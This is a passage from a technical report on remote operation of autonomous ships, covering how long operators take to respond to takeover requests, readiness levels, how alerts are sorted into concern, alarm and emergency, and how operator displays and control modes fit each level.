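| 14.0 s | 1 in 1,000 |

If the deadline is set at the average takeover time, 42% of these drivers will miss it. The share is below half because a few very slow responses pull the average above the median. For only 1 driver in 100 to miss it, the deadline has to be more than twice the average.

The choice of percentile depends on how often handovers happen and how safe the fallback is. Suppose an operator supervises six ships that each send one takeover request a week, for a total of 312 a year. If the ships allow enough time for 95% of responses, the operator will be late about 16 times a year, and each time a ship will start its fallback. At 99%, this will happen about three times a year, and at 99.9%, about once every three years. Sixteen unplanned stops a year may be tolerable in the open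 ocean but not in a shipping lane.

The 99th percentile of takeover time is hard to find in the literature. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had about 20 participants. If one response in 100 is dangerously slow, a study that records one response from each of 20 people has only an 18% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 300 people. The table's tail values are calculated from the mean and standard deviation, so they depend on the assumed distribution. With a normal distribution, the 1-in-1,000 time would be 10.0 seconds instead of 14.0.

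The 520 values in Zhang and colleagues' data don't solve this problem, because each is an average. Liang and colleagues describe them as 520 "takeover cases", which makes them sound like individual responses. The spread among the averages shows how much experiments differ, but it doesn't show how slow the slowest people in each experiment were. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set safe time budgets, because accidents may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

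Across the 397 conditions in the data, the average and standard deviation of response time had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow people down also tend to make their response times more variable. If a second ship doubles an operator's average response time, the slow responses will probably increase by more seconds than the average does. A safety margin that grows with the average would therefore be better than adding the same few seconds to every average.

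### Captains and remote operators

At sea, captains report the longest times. Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 captains about their most stressful calls to the bridge, and also asked how long they generally need to get there and understand the situation. The captains estimated an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 and 30 minutes, respectively. Nine captains estimated five minutes for an emergency, during which a ship at 18 knots travels 1.5 nautical miles. A three-minute deadline, close to the emergency average, would be too short for at least those nine.

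The captains' experience had almost no correlation with the times they gave. Wróbel and colleagues relied on memory and a small sample, so the figures are rough. It is also unclear how well they apply to a control room, where the operator is already at a screen, whereas a captain may have to get out of bed and climb several flights of stairs.

When a captain arrives on the bridge, an officer can explain what is wrong. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found this human handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 found them ineffective. A remote operator will often have only the alarms and messages. The operator saves time by not walking to the bridge, but may spend some of it working out what the officer would have explained.

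Simulator studies come closer to the remote operator's job. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people, including navigators and video gamers, supervise either one ship or three. After 5 or 30 minutes of watching, participants had to intervene twice, once when the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, and once when they had to detect the event themselves. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to respond, and only some had a decision support system.

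Participants performed worse with 20 seconds than with 60, with three ships than with one, and without the decision support system. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Thirty minutes of watching affected participants' boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. That is mildly encouraging, although half an hour is a small part of a shift.

The experiment shows that the difference between 20 and 60 seconds matters, but not that 60 seconds is enough. To test that, Veitch and colleagues would have needed to keep lengthening the time until performance stopped improving. Their design is also better suited to comparing conditions than to finding the slowest operators, because five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, as many as there were participants.

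*Foundation models on the bridge* cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova et al., 2024), which suggest that takeovers can take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The paper's own literature review found no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several ships in realistic conditions.

### Is one minute enough for a ship?

Rødseth and Wennersberg think a remote operator can very likely take over a ship in less than a minute. They base this partly on the experiment with animated traffic clips, which they read as showing that seven seconds may be enough to take over a car safely. They allow much more time for a ship because its displays and situations are different.

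But the participants in that experiment never took control. They were already looking at the screen when each clip began, had no other task to put down, and did not have to choose a manoeuvre. After about seven seconds they could say where the other cars were, but they still could not judge speeds as well as they could after 20. A ship's operator mostly needs to judge speed and course, since an echo three miles away matters only if it is going to come close. The experiment therefore supports a much weaker claim than the one Rødseth and Wennersberg draw from it.

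Their conclusion could still be right, because a minute is far longer than seven seconds. The inland vessel experiments allow a rough check. Suppose remote operators' times vary as much, relative to their average, as those of the drivers who saw the 60-second countdown, whose standard deviation was 47% of the average. The same log-normal calculation then gives:

| Average response | Operators who need more than a minute | Time that covers 99% of operators |
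| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 s | 0.4% | 51 s |
| 30 s | 4% | 77 s |
| 40 s | 13% | 102 s |

A T_MR of one minute is therefore defensible if the average is close to 20 seconds. If the average is 30 seconds, one minute would be too short for about 1 operator in 26. The inland experiments found that more than 20 seconds can be expected in simplified scenarios, so a realistic average could easily be too high. One minute is believable as a typical time for an attentive operator with one ship, but the evidence does not support it as a maximum, which T_MR has to be.

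Porathe thinks an officer who has been following events on a bridge might intervene within seconds, but a remote operator who has been dealing with another vessel is more likely to need minutes. In an earlier paper, Porathe proposed that operators make decisions about the next 1 to 10 minutes and leave split-second ones entirely to the automation. Both papers describe design concepts, and neither reports measured response times.

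On the open sea, an error in the one-minute assumption would often do no harm. In the head-on encounter between two 12-knot ships, the operator had 10 minutes, so even a T_MR of five minutes would be short enough. The accuracy of the assumption becomes critical near land, where ships are close together and have little room to manoeuvre. Braga and Fjørtoft's sample limits for port calls require a T_MR below 20 seconds for normal operation. If the inland vessel results are a guide, many operators would not meet that limit even in a simple situation.

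### Operator readiness levels

T_MR varies too much with what the operator is doing for a single value to suit every hour of the day. A value long enough for an operator busy with another ship would make the automation interrupt an attentive operator far too early, and a value set for the attentive operator would be too short for the busy one. Porathe therefore defines operator readiness levels, an idea that goes back to *Human Factors, autonomous ships and constrained coastal navigation* (Porathe, 2020).

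Each level specifies a maximum response time. The control centre schedules its operators for different levels during a shift, depending on the traffic and waters. An operator might spend part of the day looking after several ships on the open ocean and another part bringing a single ship into port. The centre can plan much of this because it knows each ship's route and the usual traffic. Porathe also thinks the variety can make the job less stressful.

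The automation receives the current level and adjusts its behaviour to the expected response time. In the head-on encounter between two 12-knot ships, with a 5-minute manoeuvre, the latest safe alert would change as follows. The response times are illustrative.

| Operator's situation | Expected maximum response | Latest alert before the ships would meet | Distance apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
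| Watching this ship | 1 min | 6 min | 2.4 miles |
| Watching several ships | 3 min | 8 min | 3.2 miles |
| Resting nearby | 10 min | 15 min | 6.0 miles |

If the operator were resting, the automation would have to sound the alert as soon as its radar detected the other ship at 6 miles. If rain reduced the radar's range, resting would no longer be safe, and someone would have to move to a higher readiness level before any other ship appeared.

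The most similar idea that has been tested is adaptive time budgets for cars. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. They infer from their review that extending the budget beyond the predicted time improves outcomes up to a point, but that an unnecessarily long budget makes them worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They don't say where that point lies. In the dissertation, Liang predicts takeover times from drivers' characteristics and spare mental capacity, measured in a driving simulator. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) adapt the takeover warning itself to the driver. They ran two user studies in which people typed text or searched for items on a display while the car drove.

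Liang restricts the approach to planned, low-urgency takeovers, such as the end of an automated stretch of motorway. Sudden hazards leave too little time to adjust anything, so they need an automated response. Readiness levels for ships would have the same limitation, since knowing that an operator needs three minutes doesn't help when another vessel turns across the bow one minute away.

Basic data on takeover times are missing for ships. Porathe's proposal is a concept, and Veitch and colleagues' comparison of one ship with three shows only that performance falls with three, without giving a maximum response time for either. Before a control centre could use readiness levels, someone would have to measure how long operators take to respond at each level, with enough people and surprise takeovers to capture the slow responses.

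A schedule also describes how ready an operator should be, which may differ from how ready they are. Someone on the highest level may be tired or looking at a colleague's screen. An alert from one ship immediately lowers the operator's readiness for the other five, so the centre would need to update the level for all of them within seconds. If the recorded level is too low, the alert comes earlier than necessary, but if it is too high, the alert comes too late. A cautious system would assume the slowest level unless the operator had recently shown otherwise.

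The driving results suggest a problem with having the software estimate each operator's response time from past alerts, because people who have longer tend to take longer. If the software gave a slow operator more warning, that operator might use the extra time, and the software would then record a longer response and give even more warning next time. An operator who always received short warnings would appear fast until a situation came up that took longer to understand. To avoid these errors, a control centre could set the levels from separate drills, in which it varied the warning time and judged both the safety and the speed of the operator's decision.

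## How conditions are sorted into concern, alarm and emergency

Designers set the level of an alert according to how bad the outcome will be if nobody acts and how soon someone must act to prevent it. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) includes both criteria in its guide to nuclear control rooms, *Advanced Control Room Alarm System* (2005). EPRI considers consequences such as injury, damage to the owner's investment and disruption to the plant.

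When an operator takes over from automation, T_DL is the time available, and whether that time is short depends on T_MR. A matrix can combine how much time the operator has with whether it is short.

| If nobody acts | T_DL is many times T_MR | T_DL is somewhat longer than T_MR | T_DL is about equal to T_MR, or shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor loss, such as a late arrival | No alert | Concern | Concern |
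| Modest damage, such as a dented hull | No alert yet | Alarm | Emergency |
| Grave harm, such as the loss of the ship | Concern | Alarm | Emergency |

The levels in these cells are one reasonable choice and do not come from a standard. Time changes the level more than severity does. Severity matters mostly in judging whether a distant problem is worth checking now, and whether a small but imminent loss should be rated higher than a concern. In the last column, the operator may respond too late, so the automation needs to have its fallback ready when it sounds the alert.

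Because the columns compare two times, the same condition can have different levels for different operators. If a ship must start to turn within eight minutes, an operator who needs one minute to respond has plenty of time and gets a concern, while one who needs six minutes gets an alarm.

### Why severity alone misleads

Suppose a cooling leak will stop a ship's only engine in ten hours, near a rocky shore where the ship could run aground. The ship is also drifting towards a channel buoy and will hit it in four minutes, denting the hull. The operator needs 20 minutes to arrange a repair for the leak and two minutes to correct the course. An operator who starts with the leak will still be arranging the repair when the ship hits the buoy, while starting with the buoy delays work on the leak by only two minutes. For now the leak is a concern and the buoy is an alarm, although the leak could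 do far more damage.

Taking alerts in order of deadline works as long as the operator can meet every deadline. When that is impossible, the operator has to prioritize by severity. If two ships each need three minutes of the operator's time within the next four minutes, the operator can help only one, and should choose the one facing the greater potential loss.

If nobody has dealt with the leak after nine and a half hours, the operator has 30 minutes left to do a 20-minute job, and the leak has gone from a concern to an alarm. The system therefore has to keep reassessing the alert level as the deadline approaches.

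### Three schemes in use

IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009), which governments adopted as resolution A.1021(26), defines four priorities of alert for ships. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) defines three categories for the flight decks of large aircraft. Many process plants follow ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, or IEC 62682, an international standard that draws on it. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a report for the ship classification society Lloyd's Register, reproduces the IEC recommendation of three or four priorities.

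| Level used here | Ships (IMO) | Flight decks (14 CFR 25.1322) | Process plants (ISA-18.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | Emergency alarm: immediate danger to life or the ship, so act immediately. Alarm: immediate attention and action | Warning: immediate awareness and immediate response | Highest or high, though automatic protection often acts instead |
| Alarm | Warning: not yet hazardous, but may become so | Caution: immediate awareness and later response | High or medium |
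| Concern | Caution: needs more than ordinary attention | Advisory: awareness, and perhaps a later response | Low, but only in part |

The flight-deck categories fit best, because the FAA defines them by how soon the crew must notice and respond. Even these fit imperfectly, since a caution requires a "subsequent" response with no stated deadline.

IMO's terms are easier to misread. Its "alarm" calls for immediate action, so this report classes it as an emergency, and IMO's "warning" is the closest match for this report's "alarm". An IMO warning ranks third of four priorities and is less urgent than an aviation warning, which requires the pilot to act at once.

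IMO has also defined "warning" in two ways. In December 2009, IMO's alerts code defined a warning as requiring "no immediate attention or action". Five months later, IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) required immediate attention to warnings, as a precaution. For an operator supervising six ships, the difference determines whether a warning from one ship should interrupt work on another.

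The process-industry priorities are ranks whose meaning depends on the plant, so two plants could reasonably draw the line between medium and high in different places. ISA's guidance covers a single review to choose each alert's threshold, consequence, operator action and priority. According to Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, plants also record how much time the operator has to respond.

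The lowest alarm priority only partly matches a concern. ISA-18.2, as quoted in Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010), defines an alarm as signalling a condition "requiring a response". A concern may only require the operator to look, so it might not count as an alarm. EPRI recommends putting status changes that need no action on a separate display.

Process plants tend not to rely on people for the fastest problems, and usually use an automatic trip instead. Under the process-safety standard IEC 61511, a plant can ordinarily credit an alert and the operator's response with reducing a risk by no more than a factor of ten. Schliemann-Haug reports that specialists typically set a limit of ten minutes for the response time they allow the operator, and that alerts allowing less than five minutes are rarely kept after review. Some cars allow a driver ten seconds, which is very short compared with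 these times.

Schliemann-Haug criticises shipping for adopting priority categories without a process for working out how long the crew has to respond. Without knowing that time, nobody can establish how urgent an alert is. The tables in IMO's alerts code illustrate the problem, because they assign priorities by type of fault. They class both a power failure in the steering gear and low pressure in the compressed air that starts the main engine as "alarms". The crew may need starting air within minutes while manoeuvring into port, but may not need it for days on the open sea with the engine running.

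Other industries let an alert's level depend on the situation. FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which advises aircraft designers, says some alerts may need a higher level in certain phases of flight. EPRI recommends allowing separate thresholds and priorities for each of up to eight plant operating modes. A ship could have one set for the open sea and another for port approaches.

### From a measurement to a level

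The simplest rule for raising an alert is a threshold. The alert sounds when a measured value reaches the threshold and clears when the value falls back below it. But if the value hovers near the threshold, the alert repeatedly turns on and off. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a separate, lower value for clearing. A time delay helps with brief spikes, because the alert sounds only if the value stays beyond the threshold for the length of the delay.

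Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, used hysteresis in a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone, with agents built on large language models doing the operator's job. The plant has 22 alerts with priorities from 1 to 3. Pump failures have priority 1, poor product quality has priority 3, and other process problems have priority 1 or 2. For a high limit L and a hysteresis h, an alert

- turns on when the measured value is at or above L,
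- turns off when the value is below L − h, and
- otherwise stays as it was.

The simulated reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar. At 4.00 bar, automatic protection stops the heating and opens the vents, and at 4.35 bar the whole plant stops. In this example, an alarm has a threshold of 3.70 bar and a hysteresis of 0.10, so it clears below 3.60. The last column shows the same alarm with a delay, which requires three consecutive readings at or above the threshold.

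| Time (min:s) | Pressure (bar) | Threshold only | With hysteresis | With hysteresis and delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | 3.62 | Off | Off | Off |
| 0:30 | 3.71 | On | On | Off |
| 1:00 | 3.68 | Off | On | Off |
| 1:30 | 3.72 | On | On | Off |
| 2:00 | 3.74 | On | On | Off |
| 2:30 | 3.71 | On | On | On |
| 3:00 | 3.66 | Off | On | On |
| 3:30 | 3.71 | On | On | On |
| 4:00 | 3.65 | Off | On | On |
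| 4:30 | 3.58 | Off | Off | Off |

With only a threshold, the operator hears three alarms in four minutes for one problem. Hysteresis reduces these to one. The delay doesn't reduce the number further here, but it would have prevented a needless alarm if the pressure had fallen after the spike at 0:30 and stayed down. It also makes the real alarm sound two minutes later.

The rule of three consecutive readings comes from another part of the same plant. Vyas and Mercangöz had the agents act when a statistical test on 42 signals, taken every half minute, exceeded its limit three times in a row, without waiting for an alert. Alerts then helped the agents diagnose the fault. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. Agents using three of the four language models reduced this to between five and eight when their actions went through a further check before execution.

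IMO's alerts code suggests delaying alerts so that normal fluctuations don't cause false ones. EPRI adds that the delay must leave the operator enough time to respond to real alerts. Because a delay uses up part of T_DL, the more urgent levels should generally have shorter delays.

Too much hysteresis can also keep an alarm on during normal operation. The operator may choose to run the simulated reactor at up to 3.4 bar. If the alarm had a hysteresis of 0.40 bar instead of 0.10, it would clear only below 3.30 bar and could stay on indefinitely. For ten of the plant's eleven automatic protections, the gap between the activation and reset values is about 5% of the activation value. The exception is the protection on reactor temperature, which activates at 348 kelvin and resets below 345. All eleven also stay on until someone requests a reset. This is sensible in an emergency because one good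 reading may not mean that the danger is over.

### Where to put the threshold

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, says that an alert should leave the operator enough time to respond before the condition escalates. For a value rising at a steady rate r, this gives

threshold = limit − r × (delay + T_MR + process response time)

The process response time is how long the plant takes to react after the operator acts. Schliemann-Haug gives the example of an overheating auxiliary engine on a ship. An engineer opens a valve to let in more cooling water, but the water takes time to arrive, and the engine may shut itself down first.

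Suppose the pressure in the simulated reactor rises by 0.05 bar per minute. If the delay is one minute, the operator needs three minutes and the reactor takes another minute to respond, the threshold must be 0.25 bar below the 4.00 bar limit, at 3.75 bar. If the pressure could rise by 0.12 bar per minute, the threshold would have to be 3.40 bar. The operator may run the reactor at up to that pressure, so an alert would sound during normal operation. No threshold would then give the operator enough time without also producing needless alerts, and the designers should either automate the response or find a way to slow the rise.

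A fixed threshold assumes a fixed rate. The agents in the simulated plant also get an estimate of the time left, calculated as

time left = (limit − current value) / rate of change

A pressure of 3.72 bar will reach 4.00 bar in seven minutes if it is rising by 0.04 bar per minute, and in two minutes if it is rising by 0.14. For an operator who needs three minutes to respond, the first case could be an alarm and the second an emergency, although the current pressure is the same. Sorting conditions this way applies the matrix's time criterion continuously.

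The estimate's accuracy depends on the measured rate. If each reading could be wrong by 0.01 bar, a rate calculated from two readings half a minute apart could be wrong by 0.04 bar per minute. The estimate could then be anything from three and a half minutes to never, instead of seven minutes. Using readings five minutes apart narrows the range to roughly six to eight minutes, but a sudden change in the rate takes longer to show. Vyas and Mercangöz treat the estimate as a short-term diagnostic aid and not as a validated prediction. It is probably best used to raise an alert above the level its threshold gives, but not to lower it.

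Systems commonly move a continuing condition to a higher level in one of two ways. They can start a timer at the first alert and raise the level if the condition still exists when the timer runs out, or they can raise it when the condition crosses a second threshold, such as "high-high" pressure above "high". EPRI prefers the second threshold because it responds to the plant getting worse, whereas a timer measures only how long the problem has lasted. In the same guide, EPRI says that the new alert should replace the old one without making the old one appear to have cleared.

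Some alerts still turn on and off repeatedly despite these measures. EPRI recommends suppressing an alert that has sounded more than a set number of times in a set period, and clearly marking it as suppressed. The suppression should end if the value goes well past the threshold, because it could otherwise hide a real emergency.

### Sound, colour and vibration

An operator should be able to tell roughly how urgent an alert is before reading it. The IMO's bridge standard indicates urgency mainly by the length of the sound, while the FAA's rule uses colour and the number of senses the alert reaches.

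| Level used here | Ship's bridge | Flight deck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency | "Alarm": flashing light, with a sound that continues until someone responds or the condition ends | "Warning": red, with cues to at least two senses |
| Alarm | "Warning": flashing light with a brief sound | "Caution": amber or yellow, with cues to at least two senses |
| Concern | "Caution": steady light | "Advisory": any colour except red or green, usually without a sound |

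Designers have little room to show urgency through loudness on a ship's bridge. IMO's alerts code calls for navigational alerts of 75 to 85 decibels at a distance of one metre, although quieter ones are acceptable if they are at least 10 decibels above the background noise. Designers therefore have to use other means, such as rhythm or words. Under the bridge standard, the crew must not be able to mistake the sound of a warning for that of an alarm.

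Alert colours mean different things in different industries. On ships, the indicators for steering and machinery "alarms" are amber, even though these alerts call for immediate action. On a flight deck, amber means the response can wait. A remote operations centre that bought equipment from both industries would have to choose one convention.

For the most urgent dangers, such as flying towards the ground, FAA guidance recommends a voice message or tone specific to that danger. The crew would have to look at a display to find out what a general warning sound meant, but a voice message such as "pull up" tells them what to do. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) adds that crews should normally be unable to cancel the unique tones for these alerts until the condition ends.

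Vibration can reach someone who is looking elsewhere or working in a noisy room. Aircraft often warn of a stall by shaking the control column, and a car can vibrate the driver's seat. When the FAA proposed replacing its 1977 rule, which prescribed separate coloured lights, it judged that alerts combining sight, sound and touch were more effective. A vibrating chair or wristband could alert a remote operator but would not easily show which of six ships needed help.

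Experiments provide better evidence on whether signals get attention than on whether they communicate a level. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over sooner with a sound than with a visual signal alone. *Dynamic Alert Design Based on Driver's Cognitive State for Take-over Request* (Umpaipant, 2024) compared mild and strong alerts in a driving simulator. Participants faced four hazards, including roadworks and an animal on the road, sometimes while typing on a phone. Distracted drivers reacted fastest to strong alerts. Dynamic alerts, which adjusted their strength to the driver's mental state, cut response times by an average of about 1.75 seconds compared with static ones. Participants did not find the strong alerts very annoying.

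These results support using a stronger signal for a distracted operator, but they are weaker evidence for grading signals by urgency. Umpaipant matched the alert's strength to the driver's distraction, not to the time left before a collision. To show that people can use graded signals, an experiment would need to give them several alerts at different levels and test whether they dealt with the most urgent first. Some drivers also took over before the alert sounded, and excluding them left gaps in the data on static alerts.

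Strong alerts also led to higher sideways acceleration, which Umpaipant interprets as more decisive manoeuvring, but it could equally mean that startled drivers swerved harder than necessary. An alarm for a ship's operator should be noticeable enough to interrupt other work but not so startling that the operator grabs the controls before looking.

### How many levels, and what happens when the top one fills up

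Most schemes have three or four levels. EPRI recommends alert systems that can handle at least six, but says control-room operators should typically see no more than three or four. The extra levels can serve other purposes, such as separating early warnings from other alerts. The agreement between industries comes from experience and guidance, so it is not experimental evidence that operators would confuse five levels. A small number makes sense because a level is useful only if it changes what the operator does. An operator who can look, prepare to take control, or act at once has little use for a fifth or sixth level.

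A level can also split when the same response is needed at different speeds. FAA's guidance puts time-critical warnings ahead of other warnings, which in effect turns three levels into four. IMO's top two priorities both call for immediate action, but the highest is mostly for dangers such as fire and flooding, where people on board may have to gather in a safe place. Norris (2019), in *Clearing the confusion*, notes that few systems on a ship can produce emergency alarms, while many can produce ordinary ones. The second level is therefore the most likely to become overcrowded on a bridge.

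Overcrowding the top level makes the most urgent problem harder to find. Suppose the most urgent alert is somewhere in that level and the operator needs 15 seconds to check each alert. If the level holds two alerts, finding the most urgent one takes about 23 seconds on average. If it holds 20, the search takes more than two and a half minutes on average and five minutes at worst. On a ship whose T_MR is three minutes, that could use up most or all of the available time.

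Ranking alerts within a level would shorten the operator's search for the one that needs action first. The FAA's rule requires such ranking for warnings and cautions where necessary. The IMO's bridge standard, by default, groups alerts by priority and then lists them in the order they occurred, which may not be the order in which they need action.

Designers have reasons to put too many conditions in the top level. The maker of a pump knows what will happen if the pump fails, but may not know what else the operator will be dealing with at the time. Someone who rates an alert too low may also be blamed for an accident, while the burden of rating it too high is spread across every operator who hears it. Schliemann-Haug similarly argues that adding an alert is cheaper and easier than finding out whether it improves safety.

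Process plants try to counter this with targets. They usually aim for about 80% of alerts to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The automation supplier Emerson suggests taking action if more than 15% are high. These figures refer to the alerts that actually sound, but some specialists apply them to the list of possible alerts instead. According to exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, they score each possible alert, give the top 5% high priority and accept whatever mix the operator then hears.

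The proportion of high-priority alerts an operator hears can differ greatly from the proportion on the list. Suppose a plant has 1,000 possible alerts, of which 50 are high priority. If each of the 50 sounds once a week and each of the others once every ten weeks, the operator hears 50 high-priority alerts and 95 others in an average week. About a third of the alerts the operator hears are high priority, even though the list meets the 5% target exactly.

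Scoring on a curve also makes an alert's level depend on the other alerts. If a ship's designers added hundreds of trivial alerts, more of the existing ones would qualify for the top 5% without becoming any more urgent. Designers would do better to rate each alert by how bad the outcome is and how soon someone must act, and then use the percentages as a check. If far more than 5% of the alerts that sound are high priority, either the ratings are too high or the ship too often gets into situations that leave its operator very little time, which lowering the ratings would not fix.

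## What the operator sees and does at each level

As an alert climbs the ladder from concern to emergency, the operator has less time and takes over more of the automation's work.

When the system raises a concern, the operator looks at the ship, compares the situation with the automation's plan, and usually does not intervene. Requiring a decision about every concern would in effect turn each one into an alarm.

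At an alarm, the operator first checks whether the automation has understood the situation, and then has four choices:

- approve the automation's plan
- change it, for example by asking for a wider turn
- veto it
- prepare to take control before the deadline.

Vetoing a plan without choosing another is risky because it leaves the ship without one while the deadline approaches. The controls should therefore make the operator choose a replacement, such as slowing down, at the same time.

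At the emergency level, the operator takes control or confirms the fallback. The fallback will start even without confirmation, but confirming can start it sooner. Suppose the automation can wait 60 seconds, and an operator who has been busy with another ship can tell immediately that understanding this one will take two or three minutes. Confirming the fallback straight away gives the ship almost a minute more to slow down.

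### Four ways to control a ship

*Ships and marine technology* (2022), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for autonomous ships, defines four operator control modes. It does not link them to alert levels, so the last column of this table is only a suggestion.

| Mode | What the operator does | ISO's examples | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Watches without influencing any necessary process | Adjusting a camera, checking trends | Concern, and the first part of an alarm |
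| Strategic control | Gives instructions to the whole fleet | Like a master's standing orders | Before any alert, or when one cause affects several ships |
| Tactical control | Changes a goal or limit, and lets the automation work out the rest | A new minimum distance from other ships, a different port | Alarm |
| Direct control | Sets a specific function or value | Moving a waypoint, switching a standby pump | Alarm or emergency |

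Tactical control suits an alarm well. When a cargo ship's automation cannot find a comfortable way past both a crossing vessel and some fishing boats, the operator might judge that half a mile from the crossing vessel is enough and reduce the minimum distance from a mile. The automation may then find a route by itself and steer the ship along it.

Direct control covers more than manual steering. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes it as the operator literally controlling the ship, but under ISO's definition an operator who moves one waypoint is also using direct control, even though the automation still operates the rudder. Control can therefore pass to a person for one function at a time. A colleague who saw only the words "direct control" on a screen would not know whether anyone was steering.

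Monitoring is narrower than what an operator does in response to a concern. The glossary in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023) has a separate term, supervision, for overseeing a system while standing by to intervene. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) divides supervisors into backup operators, who evaluate incoming information and decide whether to take over, and passive operators, who stay on standby until the system asks for help. Concerns are useful only to backup operators, so if a centre staffs quiet nights with passive operators, nobody will look at a concern until it has become an alarm.

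### A display for getting into the loop

An operator who has been dealing with another ship needs the facts of the new situation before making any of these choices. Porathe proposes a "quickly getting into the loop" display, which opens by itself when an alert sounds and shows only what this decision requires. In a sketch of the display, another ship is approaching on the port bow. The screen covers five items:

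- What is happening: an icon shows a possible collision with a ship that should give way, drawn from the angle at which someone on the bridge would see it.
- Time left: red pie charts count down to the moment when the automation will carry out its suggested manoeuvre.
- Conditions: the operator sees whether it is light or dark at the ship, along with the wind, current, waves and visibility. Poor visibility matters because a different collision rule then applies.
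- What the automation will do: a short text gives its analysis and intention, such as keeping course and speed because the other ship must give way. A chart or camera picture can add the expected tracks of both ships.
- Alternatives: the operator can choose another manoeuvre with a click, or take manual control as a last resort.

Together, these items support all three of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The icon and the conditions help the operator perceive the situation, the text helps them comprehend it, and the tracks and countdown help them project how it will develop.

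Porathe's earlier paper shows how the alternatives might look in a design for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim. When another vessel approaches from starboard, a solid green line marks the turn the automation has chosen, with a certainty score of 98. Dashed green lines mark other manoeuvres that comply with the collision regulations, and yellow and red lines mark ones that do not. The operator overrides the automation by clicking on a line.

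Giving the operator alternatives is just as useful in the engine room. The Viking Sky's automation shut down its diesel generators to protect them, apparently without crew input. Porathe suggests that a display could have given the crew the option to defer the shutdown while it continued to show oil pressure and cylinder temperatures.

If the operator does nothing, the automation carries out its plan. This is reasonable for a turn to avoid another vessel, but not for every decision. Under IMO's Code, a navigation system may deviate from the planned route within predefined limits, but it should not modify the voyage plan without approval from the master, the person in command, who may be ashore. The display should make this difference clear. An avoiding turn goes ahead when its countdown reaches zero unless the operator has objected, but a new route should go ahead only if the master has approved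 it, and the screen should show what the ship will do in the meantime.

The display depends on the automation understanding the situation correctly, a weakness Porathe acknowledges. If the automation does not notice a problem, no alert sounds and no screen opens. If it misdiagnoses the problem, the screen shows irrelevant information and the operator loses time.

Besides losing time, the operator may miss a mistake by the automation, because the screen leaves out whatever the automation classifies as irrelevant, and that may include the clue that would expose the mistake. For example, the automation might misidentify a tug and the barge it is towing as two separate vessels and plan to pass between them, across the towline. The display would show a simple icon, a green line and a high certainty score, and a hurried operator may well approve the plan.

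Designers can reduce this danger by putting the live camera picture beside the automation's interpretation, so the operator can check one against the other. *Foundation models on the bridge* uses a prototype control room that emphasises the camera view and shows clearly who is in control. The paper's vision-language model is also meant to reduce the misdiagnosis itself. Ordinary collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, so it cannot recognise a flag that means divers are in the water. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices of manoeuvre matched human judgements better than simple geometric rules did and kept the boat farther from fires. This is encouraging, but 40 scenes are too few to show how often such a model would misread something rare.

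Porathe's desk research cannot show how many seconds the display would save or whether operators would notice a wrong diagnosis. An experiment could test both by including a few encounters that the automation is set up to misdiagnose.

### A van that stops before it calls for help

*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes a working graded system of this kind, which researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany built for a self-driving parcel van. They added an onboard monitor, which they call a dependability cage, to the van's driving software. The monitor uses the van's speed and steering to calculate a safe zone ahead, and registers an obstacle when more than a set number of laser-scanner readings fall inside that zone. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops if leaves cover the lens or the light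 is poor. A remote operator can supervise several vans and see each one's driving mode, trip progress and sensor status, and whether its safe zone is clear.

The van is always in one of four states.

| State | Who drives | Who is responsible for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full autonomous driving | Automation | Automation |
| Limited autonomous driving | Automation, with a smaller safety distance | Automation and operator |
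| Remote manual driving | Operator | Operator |
| Emergency stop | Nobody, because the van is stationary | Operator |

Suppose a rubbish bin narrows the road. The monitor detects it inside the safe zone, stops the van and calls the operator, who checks the camera image and selects limited autonomous driving. This reduces the required safety distance, so the van can try to squeeze past. Once through, the van sends a request to return to full autonomy, which the operator approves after checking that the road is clear. If the obstacle is a person playing with a ball, the operator waits until the person has gone and then restores full autonomy directly. If leaves cover the camera, the operator cannot solve the problem remotely and asks the postman to clean the lens.

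In all three examples that Aniculaesei and colleagues give of their method, graceful degradation, the van goes from full autonomy straight to a stop, although the name suggests that it gives up its functions one at a time. The operator then decides, step by step, how much autonomy to restore. Because the van is stationary, the operator can usually take as long as necessary to understand the scene. A large ship needs a long distance to stop and may drift afterwards, so its operator often has to decide while it is moving.

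Limited autonomous driving illustrates what approval means at the alarm level. The van passes the bin only because a person has judged that a smaller margin is safe. That person must watch the van until it has passed the bin, and so cannot properly supervise any other vehicle.

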